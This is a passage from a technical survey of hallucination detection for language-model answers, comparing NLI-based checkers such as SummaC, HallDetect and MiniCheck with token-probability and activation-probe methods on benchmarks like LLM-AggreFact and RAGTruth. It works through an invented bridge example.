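A maximum is sensitive to a single mistake. A document of 50 sentences gives the NLI model 50 chances to find support that isn't there. The second version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bins and counts how many of the column's values fall into each. With only five bins, the column for the first summary sentence would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. The score of summary sentence $j$ is a weighted sum of its counts $n_{jh}$:

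$$s_j = \sum_{h=1}^{50} w_h \, n_{jh}$$

The weights $w_h$ are the same for every sentence, which makes this a small convolution. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 examples, including summaries that a program had deliberately corrupted. The summary's final score is the average of its sentence scores.

SummaC tests both versions on six collections of human-labeled summaries. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported summaries that a detector passes and the share of unsupported summaries that it flags. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

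| Method | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Check for names missing from the document | 56.8% | 55,900 |
| NLI on the whole document and summary | 61.3% | 6,200 |
| QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers | 69.4% | 23 |
| SummaC, maximum and mean | 72.1% | 435 |
| SummaC, learned convolution | 74.4% | 433 |

The convolution's results varied widely across individual collections. It reached 89.5% on one but only 62.7% on another, where QuestEval did better. Each collection also had its own threshold, set using labelled examples, so these figures are somewhat better than a user could expect on new, unlabelled text.

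A further experiment complicates the explanation about length. With an NLI model trained on MNLI alone, replacing whole texts with sentence pairs raised the simpler version's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, the score was 72.1% either way, so better training data had closed the gap without any splitting. Models trained only on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, did worse than those trained on MNLI, scoring between 56% and 67%.

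### The bridge answer in NLI probabilities

The following probabilities for the Velm Bridge answer are invented. Each row uses the passage sentence most relevant to the claim, and we assume that no other sentence gives a higher probability of entailment or contradiction.

| Claim | Relevant sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened in 1931 | First | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
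| B: shut for repairs in 1979 | Third | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C: 421 metres long | Second | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| D: Moe designed the town hall | Second | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| E: country's finest bridge | First | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

These scores correctly rank B above C, reversing the order given by word overlap. The improvement depends on the model distinguishing 412 from 421 and placing 1979 between 1978 and 1980. If it fails to place the year correctly, B might get 0.15 for entailment, 0.75 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction, and the detector would treat this supported claim much like the baseless D.

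SummaC's simpler version averages the five entailment probabilities, which gives the answer a score of 0.37. In a longer answer, the average can hide an error. If nine claims score 0.97 and one scores 0.02, the mean is 0.88, and the answer would pass most thresholds.

A detector can instead use the lowest claim score, which would be 0.02 in both cases. This catches isolated errors but makes false alarms more common in long answers. If the model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of triggering a false alarm.

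### Atomic claims and HallDetect

A sentence can also be too large a unit to check. A source might support one half of "The bridge, which opened in 1931, is 421 metres long" and contradict the other, but an NLI model gives the whole sentence one set of probabilities. Newer detectors use a language model to split answers into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. *HalluScan* (2026), for example, extracts these claims, finds the most similar evidence passage for each, and subtracts the average entailment probability from 1. The average can still hide an error, as in SummaC.

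HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, introduced, follows the opposite principle: one contradicted claim is enough to reject an answer. A small language model first copies out the claims. The program then divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, and an NLI model compares each claim with every chunk. The score of claim $c$ is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability:

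$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(E \mid k, c) - \max_k P(C \mid k, c)$$

The two maxima can come from different chunks. If every claim scores above zero, HallDetect subtracts the geometric mean of the scores from 1 and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, it flags the answer regardless of the other scores.

Assuming that the larger chunks change nothing, the five bridge claims score 0.96, 0.75, −0.93, −0.02 and 0.01. C alone is enough to reject the answer, and so is D, even though the passage contains nothing about a town hall and D's contradiction probability is only 0.06. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the rule as a response to confident contradiction, but the formula requires only that contradiction be at least as probable as entailment, however small both are.

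This makes the scoring of baseless claims unpredictable. An answer with nine claims like A and one like D gets the maximum hallucination score of 1. If E replaces D, the geometric mean is $(0.96^9 \times 0.01)^{1/10} \approx 0.61$, so the hallucination score is 0.39 and the answer passes. A difference of 0.03 between two claims that the NLI model classifies as neutral with near certainty changes whether the answer passes.

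Extraction can lose errors too. HallDetect checks at most ten claims per answer, so it never examines an error in an eleventh.

On news summaries, HallDetect's strict rule caught more unsupported summaries than NLI on the whole text, but it also wrongly flagged more supported ones. NLI on the whole text found 52% of the unsupported summaries, and its precision, the share of flagged summaries that were unsupported, was 83%. With the Gemma-2-9B model extracting the claims, HallDetect found 96% with a precision of 64%. This raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.64 to 0.77. Comparing the summary with five newly generated ones gave an F1 of 0.73 with the same model, so HallDetect's lead over that method was modest.

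F1 can make frequent flagging look better than it is. If half of all summaries were unsupported, flagging every summary would give an F1 of 0.67. On dialogue summaries, where HallDetect's best F1 was 0.36, more than three quarters of its flags were false. On biomedical questions, its F1 varied from 0.46 to 0.67 depending on the model that extracted the claims, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the method is stable across models.

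All the results come from single runs. They also don't show how much of the gain comes from atomic claims, because the whole-text comparison used neither atomic claims nor chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the most important missing comparison is with MiniCheck, a checker trained specifically for this task.

### Checkers trained on documents and claims

General NLI models learn from pairs of short texts, but a checker can learn directly from documents and claims. AlignScore was an early example. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes it as a single alignment function for comparing texts, and the LLM-AggreFact benchmark's maintainers class it as a model trained on several tasks at once.

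*MiniCheck* (2024) describes small models trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote. The examples contain realistic errors and train the models to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. A version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. This training reduces the need for a separate program to split each claim into individual facts.

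The same project introduced LLM-AggreFact, which now combines 11 datasets. Each item is a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. Contradicted and baseless claims get the same label. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that a later model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, took first place after training on synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B across the 11 datasets.

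Since then, decision models have taken the lead. They answer a closed question, such as whether a document supports a claim, with a probability instead of generated text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that decision models held the top five places on 15 November 2026, with averages from 78.5% to 79.5%. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max ranked highest. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, also scored 79.5%. It combines the answers of two decision models and a general-purpose language model, and accepts a contradiction only when two of them agree.

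| Dataset | Material | MiniCheck-7B | nimble-v4-max | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | | 77.4% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 65.5% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 77.8% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia statements and their sources | 83.0% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| RAGTruth | Answers written from supplied text | 84.0% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
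| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 59.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% |

The average has risen by about two points since MiniCheck-7B, which is about the width of GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval. The leading systems all score around 60% on ExpertQA, only ten points better than guessing. The labels are public, so any of these systems may have been trained on some of them.

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. The system's code is closed, but they published its verdict on each of the 29,320 test claims, so others can verify the score. It is less clear that combining models helps. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6% and the full system 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

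The two systems have similar scores but make different mistakes. Averaged over the datasets in that sample, the general-purpose model caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 20.3% of supported ones. The full system caught 77.5% and wrongly flagged 17.5%. Requiring two models to agree on a contradiction reduces false alarms but increases missed errors, the opposite effect to HallDetect's rule.

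In the RAGTruth part of the test, only 8% of claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims. That comes to about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones, so two thirds of its flags were false. One of its decision models, used alone, caught only 79% of the unsupported claims, but only about half of its flags were false.

Training a checker on data from the field where it will be used can also improve it. In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov entered an NLI model in a competition on scientific question answering. After further training on the competition's data, it did better than more elaborate combinations of features and prompted language models. In *FISCAL* (2025), training on synthetic financial examples raised MiniCheck-7B's accuracy from 72% to 87% on the project's own data, but only from 69% to 76% and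 from 59% to 63% on two other financial benchmarks. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on how closely new claims resemble the training examples.

### Evidence by type of error

LLM-AggreFact shows how often a checker is right, but its labels don't show which kinds of error it misses. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, studied this with 2,250 summaries of news articles. Three crowd workers labelled each sentence as factual or not, and gave each error one of seven types. The types fall into three groups, which statements about the Velm Bridge can illustrate:

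| Group | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Wrong relation, wrong participant or attribute, wrong time or place | The bridge opened in 1980. |
| Between statements | Unclear or wrong pronoun, wrong order or cause | The bridge opened after its repairs. |
| Impossible to verify | Information missing from the article, meaningless grammar | Moe also designed the town hall. |

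Claim C belongs to the first group, and D and E to the third.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested two entailment methods. FactCC is trained on artificial errors and checks whole sentences, while DAE checks the grammatical links between words. To find each method's strengths, they removed one group of errors at a time and measured how much the method's correlation with human judgments fell.

FactCC was the best method for detecting errors within one statement, but almost useless for errors between statements. DAE was the best at detecting errors between statements, presumably because it examines how words relate to each other. Both detected unverifiable content fairly well. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words in context, succeeded mostly on unverifiable content and was weak on errors within a statement. This supports using entailment to detect errors that keep the passage's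 vocabulary, which embedding similarity tends to miss.

However, all the correlations were low. On the longer CNN/DM summaries, FactCC correlated at 0.36 with human judgments, barely above BERTScore's 0.35. On the one-sentence XSum summaries, its correlation fell to 0.07. The researchers attribute the drop to the large amount of outside information in XSum summaries, although their analysis by error type suggests that entailment methods handle such information fairly well. The drop may also have occurred because 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error, which left few good ones for a method to distinguish.

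The workers who labeled the sentences agreed well on whether a sentence was factual, with 91% siding with the majority, but less on the type of error. On CNN/DM, both entailment methods did worse on summaries from newer, pretrained models than on those from older ones. FRANK is therefore better evidence of the methods' relative strengths than of how a current checker would perform.

A small comparison by Hobbs and Hinson suggests some of the same errors remain difficult. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore correctly judged 15 claims that one of its decision models got wrong. The errors it caught were mostly swapped sides in a dispute, wrong times or quantities, and a writer the article never named. In eight of the 15 cases, reading the summary one sentence at a time revealed the wrong detail. AI agents did this analysis and no person checked it, so it is weak evidence. GauntletScore still missed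 24 of the dataset's 57 unsupported claims.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The passage supports the claim "The bridge that Moe designed opened in 1931", but the opening year and the designer are in different sentences, and neither sentence entails the whole claim. Splitting it into two atomic claims solves the problem. Splitting can't help with "The bridge closed for repairs 47 years after it opened", because that claim is about the interval between two dates in different sentences. Checking it requires a larger piece of evidence, which HallDetect provides by including the whole document among its chunks. MiniCheck's training examples address the same problem by teaching the model to combine sentences. Laban and colleagues tried two-sentence blocks, which improved the convolution's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points. Such blocks also wouldn't contain both the first and third sentences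 of the bridge passage.

The 47 years are a second difficulty because the model has to subtract 1931 from 1978. An NLI model has no separate step for calculation and must rely on patterns from its training. An explicit rule for numbers is one remedy, but GauntletScore's rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. The benchmark has more supported claims than unsupported ones, and the rule affected about 0.5% of each group, so the harm and benefit nearly cancel in proportion. A more useful program would have to extract the dates and subtract them, which is harder than comparing two lists of numbers.

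Pronouns cause errors when a program separates them from the words they refer to. The second sentence of the passage, which begins "It was designed by Ingrid Moe", doesn't name the Velm Bridge. If another retrieved passage contained the sentence "It is 300 metres long" about the Tarn Bridge, an NLI model could classify it as contradicting a correct statement of the Velm Bridge's length. HallDetect's rule can reject a correct answer because of one such mistake. Oukelmoun and colleagues name these false contradictions as the main weakness of their system.

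Replacing pronouns before splitting the answer would prevent this, but HallDetect's instructions for the split forbid rephrasing so that the extracting model doesn't silently correct an error. A separate step that changes only pronouns would preserve the claim if it identified the right referent.

Short answers need a different kind of rewriting. If a user asks when the bridge opened and the model answers "1931", the hypothesis is only a number, which a passage can't entail. Combining the question and answer into "The Velm Bridge opened in 1931" gives the NLI model a full sentence to check. However, this can add information that the answer didn't assert. Combining "In what year did Moe finish the town hall?" with "1931" produces a sentence claiming that Moe finished the town hall, which came from the user's question.

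Wrong evidence is harder to correct, because an NLI model compares a claim only with the text it receives. A method that selects one passage by similarity, as *HalluScan* does, may choose a passage that shares the claim's vocabulary but lacks the relevant fact, making a supported claim look unsupported. Comparing the claim with every chunk avoids this if the document contains the right text, but it takes more model runs and creates more chances for a false match. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* describes a correction that also uses the entailments and contradictions within each text, and reports a five-point gain over other NLI methods that need no training.

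None of these remedies helps if the search missed the right document or returned one containing a false statement. GauntletScore normally searches the web and weights some sources more than others, but Hobbs and Hinson turned both features off for the test because LLM-AggreFact supplies the evidence. Scores on that benchmark therefore measure how well a system checks claims against that evidence, and exclude retrieval errors.

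## Token probabilities under good and poor retrieval

Similarity and entailment scores depend only on the text of the answer and the evidence. Token probabilities also reflect how the model generated the answer. If the model's input contains the Velm Bridge passage and its answer so far is "It is", the next token should be "412" with high probability and "421" with low probability. If the answer contains "421", that token's low probability signals a possible error, even though the rest of the sentence copies the passage.

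Token probabilities also depend on what the model learned in training, so a model can give a high probability to a statement that the retrieved passage doesn't support. This problem matters most when the search has returned too little text.

### Scores from token probabilities

Written as a formula, the perplexity of an answer whose tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p_j\right)$$

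Two simpler scores are the mean and the minimum of the probabilities. The table compares claim C with a correct version of the same sentence. The probabilities are invented, and each word or number counts as one token.

| Answer | It | is | number | metres | long | Perplexity | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 421 metres long | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
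| It is 412 metres long | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

All three scores correctly make the first sentence look more doubtful.

Entropy and margin also use the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't write. The entropy at one position in the answer is

$$h = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. Suppose the candidates for the bridge's length are 412 with a probability of 0.85, 400 with 0.10 and 421 with 0.05. The entropy is 0.52 and the margin is 0.75. If all three were equally likely, the entropy would rise to 1.10 and the margin would fall to 0.

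Neither value depends on which candidate the model generated, so both are the same for the two sentences in the table. They show when a model spread probability across several numbers, but they don't detect errors where random sampling picked an unlikely one.

As with entailment scores, averaging can hide an error in a long answer. If claim C is part of a 100-token answer whose other 95 tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole answer is 1.14 with the wrong number and 1.11 with the right one. If every token in a fully supported answer had a probability of 0.87, its perplexity would be 1.15, so it would look worse than the answer with the error.

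The minimum stays at 0.05 however long the answer is, but one unlikely word in a supported claim can cause a false alarm. In claim B, "shut" might have a probability of only 0.04 because "closed" is more obvious. B would then rank as more doubtful than C, even though the passage supports B.

### Inserted errors in answers of similar length

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) tested these scores with four open models: Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each model answered questions from SQuAD, where each question concerns a single Wikipedia passage, and HotpotQA, where the answer usually depends on facts from two articles, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset.

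The supported answers came from an ordinary retrieval system. For the unsupported ones, the researchers told the model to make one small change that the passage didn't support. It could replace a name, date or number, link two facts in a way the passage didn't, or add a plausible detail. A language-model judge then had to confirm that the result was unsupported. Claim C could have come from such an instruction.

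Length can reveal which answers are artificial, so the researchers matched supported and unsupported answers by word count. A classifier that used only length then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. Each combination had between 746 and 2,208 answers, and the supported ones averaged 26 to 31 words.

Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91, while the best of three text-based methods had one between 0.68 and 0.84. Perplexity scored higher in every combination. The text-based methods were BERTScore, an NLI model and LettuceDetect, a detector trained to mark unsupported stretches of an answer.

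Ansari and Agrahari also combined perplexity, the mean and minimum token probabilities, and the distance between the embeddings of answer and evidence in a logistic regression. The regression did not improve the ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.86 over the eight combinations, compared with 0.87 for perplexity alone. It did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of unsupported answers from 0.072 to 0.035.

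In every combination, the combined score had a threshold at which at least 95% of its flags were correct. At that precision, perplexity alone caught a median of 37% of the unsupported answers, and the combined score caught 30%. Precision would be lower in most real systems, where unsupported answers are rarer. If half of the matched answers were unsupported, the same perplexity threshold would produce about as many false flags as correct ones in a system where only 5% of answers were unsupported.

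The way the researchers made the errors also favours perplexity. The model wrote the supported answers from the question and passages, so it tends to give their tokens high probabilities. The altered answers came from an additional instruction, but the researchers calculated their probabilities without it, so a replaced date is almost bound to be improbable. When a model makes a mistake on its own, it is often because the wrong token was already fairly likely.

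### With one passage, low perplexity can be a bad sign

A second test used errors that arose without such an instruction. The researchers gave the models only the top-ranked passage and had a language model judge whether the passage supported each answer. In other runs, they supplied two, three or four passages. Each row of the table covers 100 answers:

| Model and dataset | Passages | Unsupported answers | AUROC of perplexity | 95% confidence interval |
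|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 | 0.180 to 0.400 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 | 0.644 to 0.852 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 | 0.724 to 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 | 0.069 to 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 | 0.658 to 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 | 0.741 to 0.905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 2 | 42 | 0.634 | 0.521 to 0.746 |
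| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 4 | 33 | 0.620 | 0.501 to 0.735 |

An AUROC of 0.285 is worse than guessing. The supported answer had the higher perplexity in about 71% of the pairs, so a user who trusted the more probable answer would usually have picked the unsupported one.

Ansari and Agrahari attribute this to the model's internal knowledge. Suppose a search about the Velm Bridge returns only the sentence "The Velm Bridge opened in 1931", and the user asks who designed it. If the model's training data often named Ingrid Moe as the designer, it might write her first and last names with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98, for a perplexity of 1.04. The answer would be correct but unsupported, because the retrieved sentence doesn't mention a designer.

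Another user asks when the bridge opened. If many texts in the training data gave the year as 1932, the model might follow the passage and write "1931" with a probability of only 0.6. The passage supports this answer, but its perplexity is 1.67. Perplexity ranks the two answers in the wrong order because it measures how predictable each one is from the passage and the model's internal knowledge together.

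The effect of a second passage makes sense for HotpotQA, because one passage seldom contains both facts that a question requires. When the input includes more of the relevant text, the model has fewer gaps to fill from memory, and statements that depart from the text become less probable.

Refusals, as well as internal knowledge, may have contributed to the reversal. When Ansari and Agrahari read the answers, they found some refusals that repeated names from the question that weren't in the passage. Refusals tend to have low perplexity because they use stock phrases. If the judge labels them unsupported, they lower the AUROC of perplexity even though they don't mislead anyone. The researchers don't report how many answers were refusals, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal they caused.

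The figures are fragile. Only 7 of Qwen's 100 one-passage answers on SQuAD were supported, so moving one of them from one end of the ranking to the other would change the AUROC by 0.14. The researchers labelled five one-passage combinations and highlight the two where the score reversed.

The rows for one passage and for several passages also come from separate experiments, which may have differed in more than the number of passages. On SQuAD, a single passage should be enough if it is the right one, yet the number of unsupported answers fell from 93 with one passage to 43 with two. For Llama, perplexity remained a weak signal even with four passages.

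A second language model agreed with the first judge on 99.8% of the one-passage labels and 93.9% of the others. The labels are therefore consistent, but two models can make the same mistake, such as treating refusals as unsupported claims.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) independently supports the broader conclusion that retrieval disrupts uncertainty scores. The paper gives five rules for how a good score should change when a model receives a document. For example, uncertainty should fall if the document supports the model's original answer, and rise if the model repeats that answer even though the document contradicts it. If the document is irrelevant and the answer doesn't change, uncertainty should stay about the same.

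Existing methods satisfied only two of the five rules and broke the other three in most cases. Adjusting the scores according to the rules improved their AUROC. Soudani and colleagues judged answers by correctness, and their rules assume that the document is accurate, so their problem differs slightly from detecting unsupported claims.

### Scoring text that another model wrote

Ansari and Agrahari also applied their scores to 875 question-answering examples from RAGTruth. Other models had written these answers, so the four models only scored them. The AUROC of perplexity ranged from 0.515 to 0.615 and averaged 0.584, only a little better than guessing.

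The mean token probability did better than perplexity with all four scoring models and averaged 0.632. The combined score averaged 0.643, so the extra features added only 0.011. Perplexity may have done worse because its logarithm gives heavy weight to very unlikely tokens. One token with a probability of 0.001 raises the sum in the formula about as much as 66 tokens with a probability of 0.9. Text from a model other than the scoring model probably contains more of these unlikely tokens, simply because the two models tend to use different wording.

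Other researchers question whether a substitute model's uncertainty is worth measuring. *SIRIN*, a detection toolkit by Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), leaves uncertainty scores out of its RAGTruth results because a substitute's uncertainty poorly matches the original model's. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that the substitution biases an evaluation, so they measured each model's uncertainty on text that it had written.

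Some results on RAGTruth are still better than guessing. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as the scoring model on RAGTruth's three tasks. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.630, but average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.370, another reversal. Pooling the tasks may have contributed to this result, because they differ in how predictable their answers are and how often those answers contain errors.

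### Where the signal appears in an unsupported claim

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) took RAGTruth answers from four open models and recovered the probabilities of every token by rerunning the same models, rather than using a substitute model. Human labels mark the exact words that the evidence doesn't support, with 1,395 to 1,953 marked spans per model.

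Entropy and perplexity distinguished the first token of an unsupported span from supported tokens fairly well, with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same span, the AUROC was barely above 0.5. Claim D, "Moe also designed the town hall", shows how this can happen. The word "town" might have a probability of 0.02 because the passage doesn't mention one. After "town", "hall" is an obvious continuation and might have a probability of 0.97.

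Most of the signal in an unsupported span comes from one token. The median span has six to eight tokens, so most of the tokens in an error look normal, and a detector that averages over the claim or the whole answer dilutes the signal.

However, a detector can't simply look for first tokens. An AUROC of 0.8 is less useful for tokens than for whole answers, because each answer contains many tokens. A threshold that flagged only 10% of supported tokens would still flag about 20 in a 200-token answer. The strength of the signal also varied widely between answers.

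Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of unsupported spans with supported tokens in general. Unsupported spans often begin with a name, number or other detail, while supported text includes many predictable words such as "the" and "of". The experiment therefore doesn't show how well entropy separates an unsupported number from a supported one.

### Separating doubt about facts from doubt about wording

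Fadeeva and colleagues note that a model may spread its probability over several tokens because of uncertainty about what to mention next, which synonym to use, or which fact to state. Only uncertainty about the fact is a reason to suspect an error, so their method, claim-conditioned probability, tries to remove the other two.

At each word, the method collects up to ten likely alternatives and substitutes each into the text so far. An NLI model compares the altered text with the original. If the altered text entails the original, the alternative counts as the same claim in different words. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a competing version of the fact. The method discards neutral alternatives because they would have started a different claim. The word's score is

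$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P_{\text{ent}}}{P_{\text{ent}} + P_{\text{con}}}$$

where $P_{\text{ent}}$ and $P_{\text{con}}$ are the total probabilities of the entailing and contradicting alternatives. The word that the model actually wrote belongs to the entailing group.

Suppose the candidates after "It was" in claim B are "closed" (probability 0.80), "designed" (0.10), "reopened" (0.06) and "shut" (0.04). "Closed" means the same as "shut", "reopened" contradicts it, and "designed" begins a different claim, so it is left out. The score of "shut" is therefore $0.84/0.90$, or 0.93, although its own probability is only 0.04. In claim C, the alternatives 412 and 400 both contradict 421, so the score of 421 stays at 0.05.

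The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of its word scores, with function words such as "the" counting as 1. If the other words in C have scores of 1, its uncertainty is 0.95. If the NLI model recognises the synonym and distinguishes the numbers, the method corrects the false alarm about B and keeps the warning about C.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies that language models wrote from memory. With labels from an automatic fact-checker, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across four models writing in English, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for perplexity. On 100 claims with human labels, the method reached 0.78 and perplexity 0.65. The method added 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the separate step that splits the text into claims.

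The experiment measured whether claims agreed with Wikipedia, and the models weren't given a retrieved passage, so it doesn't show whether the method would work when claims must be supported by one. Removing uncertainty about which synonym to use can't help when a model confidently supplies a fact from memory, because there is no uncertainty about the fact to detect.

### Using the distribution of entropy across the answer

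Another way to limit the damage from averaging is to include the most uncertain position in the score. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, do this with the Calibrated Entropy Score. They first collect the token entropies of answers known to be sound. Let $F_0(z)$ be the share of those entropies that are no higher than $z$. If a new answer has a mean entropy of $\bar{h}$ and a maximum of $h_{\max}$, its score is

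$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean is higher than 60% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 98%, the score is $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.98}$, or about 0.77. Another version uses all available answers as the reference, without labels, assuming that most are sound.

In long answers, a high maximum token entropy adds little evidence of an error, because even sound ones almost always contain a very uncertain token. Under the paper's assumption that token entropies are independent, the average value of $F_0(h_{\max})$ for a sound answer with $m$ tokens is $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 100.

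Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 model-dataset pairs. The entropy distributions for correct and incorrect answers differed in shape in all 80 pairs, even after the researchers removed the difference in means. The practical gain was small. For Llama-3-8B, the version of their method without labels beat perplexity on five datasets and did worse on three, with differences in AUROC between −0.008 and +0.021.

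The researchers used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution and to measure performance, and the labels came from a small GPT model. They acknowledge that the score is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens, which would include claim C on its own, and that it can't detect an error whose entropies resemble those of a sound answer.

Shapiro and colleagues' detector, HALT (unrelated to HALT-RAG), uses much more of the sequence. For each token, it takes 20 log-probabilities, normally those of the chosen token and its 19 most likely alternatives, and adds five derived features such as the entropy and the chosen token's rank. A small recurrent network processes these 25 numbers token by token, both forwards and backwards, keeping a summary of the tokens it has already processed. It then averages its output over the 15% of positions with the strongest internal response, so a short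 burst of uncertainty is less likely to be averaged out by normal tokens.

HALT, which uses the sequence of token probabilities, reached a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the best classifier that used only summary statistics. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for sound and hallucinated answers. The benchmark includes mistakes in mathematics and logic as well as unsupported claims, so the comparison covers more than faithfulness to a source.

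On RAGTruth alone, HALT's AUROC was 0.707, better than the 0.630 for perplexity but well below LettuceDetect's 0.826. HALT and LettuceDetect both had RAGTruth examples in their training data, but LettuceDetect had the advantage of processing the text, while HALT used only token probabilities.

HALT also needs retraining for each scoring model. When Shapiro and colleagues trained it on Llama's probabilities and applied it to Qwen's, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, compared with 0.51 for weighted random guessing. Models differ in how they distribute probability, so a pattern that signals an error in one may be normal in another.

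Most of the evaluation used existing answers written by other models. In a smaller test, Llama wrote the answers itself, and HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on conversational questions and 0.59 on news summaries. In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a similar but smaller detector that uses only the entropies of the first 64 tokens. They report better results on unfamiliar datasets than other methods that need little compute, but they tested it on only one model, which has a billion parameters.

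### Probabilities compared with internal activations

A language model computes token probabilities from intermediate numbers called activations, which may contain information that is missing from the probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations, so using one requires access to the model's internals.

Parchiev and colleagues compared token probabilities with activations on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage can't answer. The probabilities and activations came from Qwen3-4B, the model that wrote the answers. Three uncertainty scores had AUROCs of 0.588 to 0.674, and average token entropy scored highest. Combining the strongest scores raised the AUROC only to 0.690, while the best probe of the activations reached 0.784.

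Some of the difference arises because the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the individual uncertainty scores needed none. A trained judge based on the same Qwen model did better still, at 0.870. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.846 as a judge without task-specific training.

On RAGTruth's question-answering examples, one of the probes reached 0.879 and an ensemble reached 0.880, although the activations came from Qwen3-4B and other models had written the answers. A probe can succeed because Qwen processes the evidence, question and answer together, so the classifier can learn to recognise a mismatch among them without information about the answering model's uncertainty.

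Parchiev and colleagues also used SQuAD 2.0 to examine poor retrieval more directly, testing whether detectors could tell from the question and passage alone if the passage contained an answer. The three uncertainty scores had AUROCs of only 0.520 to 0.588, while a classifier previously trained on entailment reached 0.913. Uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to whether the evidence is sufficient, which a user must know before treating low perplexity as reassuring.

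One remedy is to check the evidence separately before the model answers. Parchiev and colleagues tried this in SimpleMem, a system that retrieves notes from earlier conversations. GPT-5.4-mini first judged whether the notes were sufficient and later whether they supported the answer. Accuracy was 62.4% across all answers and 79.3% among those that passed both checks, but the system withheld 35.9% of answers. A filter that removed only wrong answers would have reached 78.0% accuracy by withholding 20%.

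## Disagreement among repeated answers: semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT

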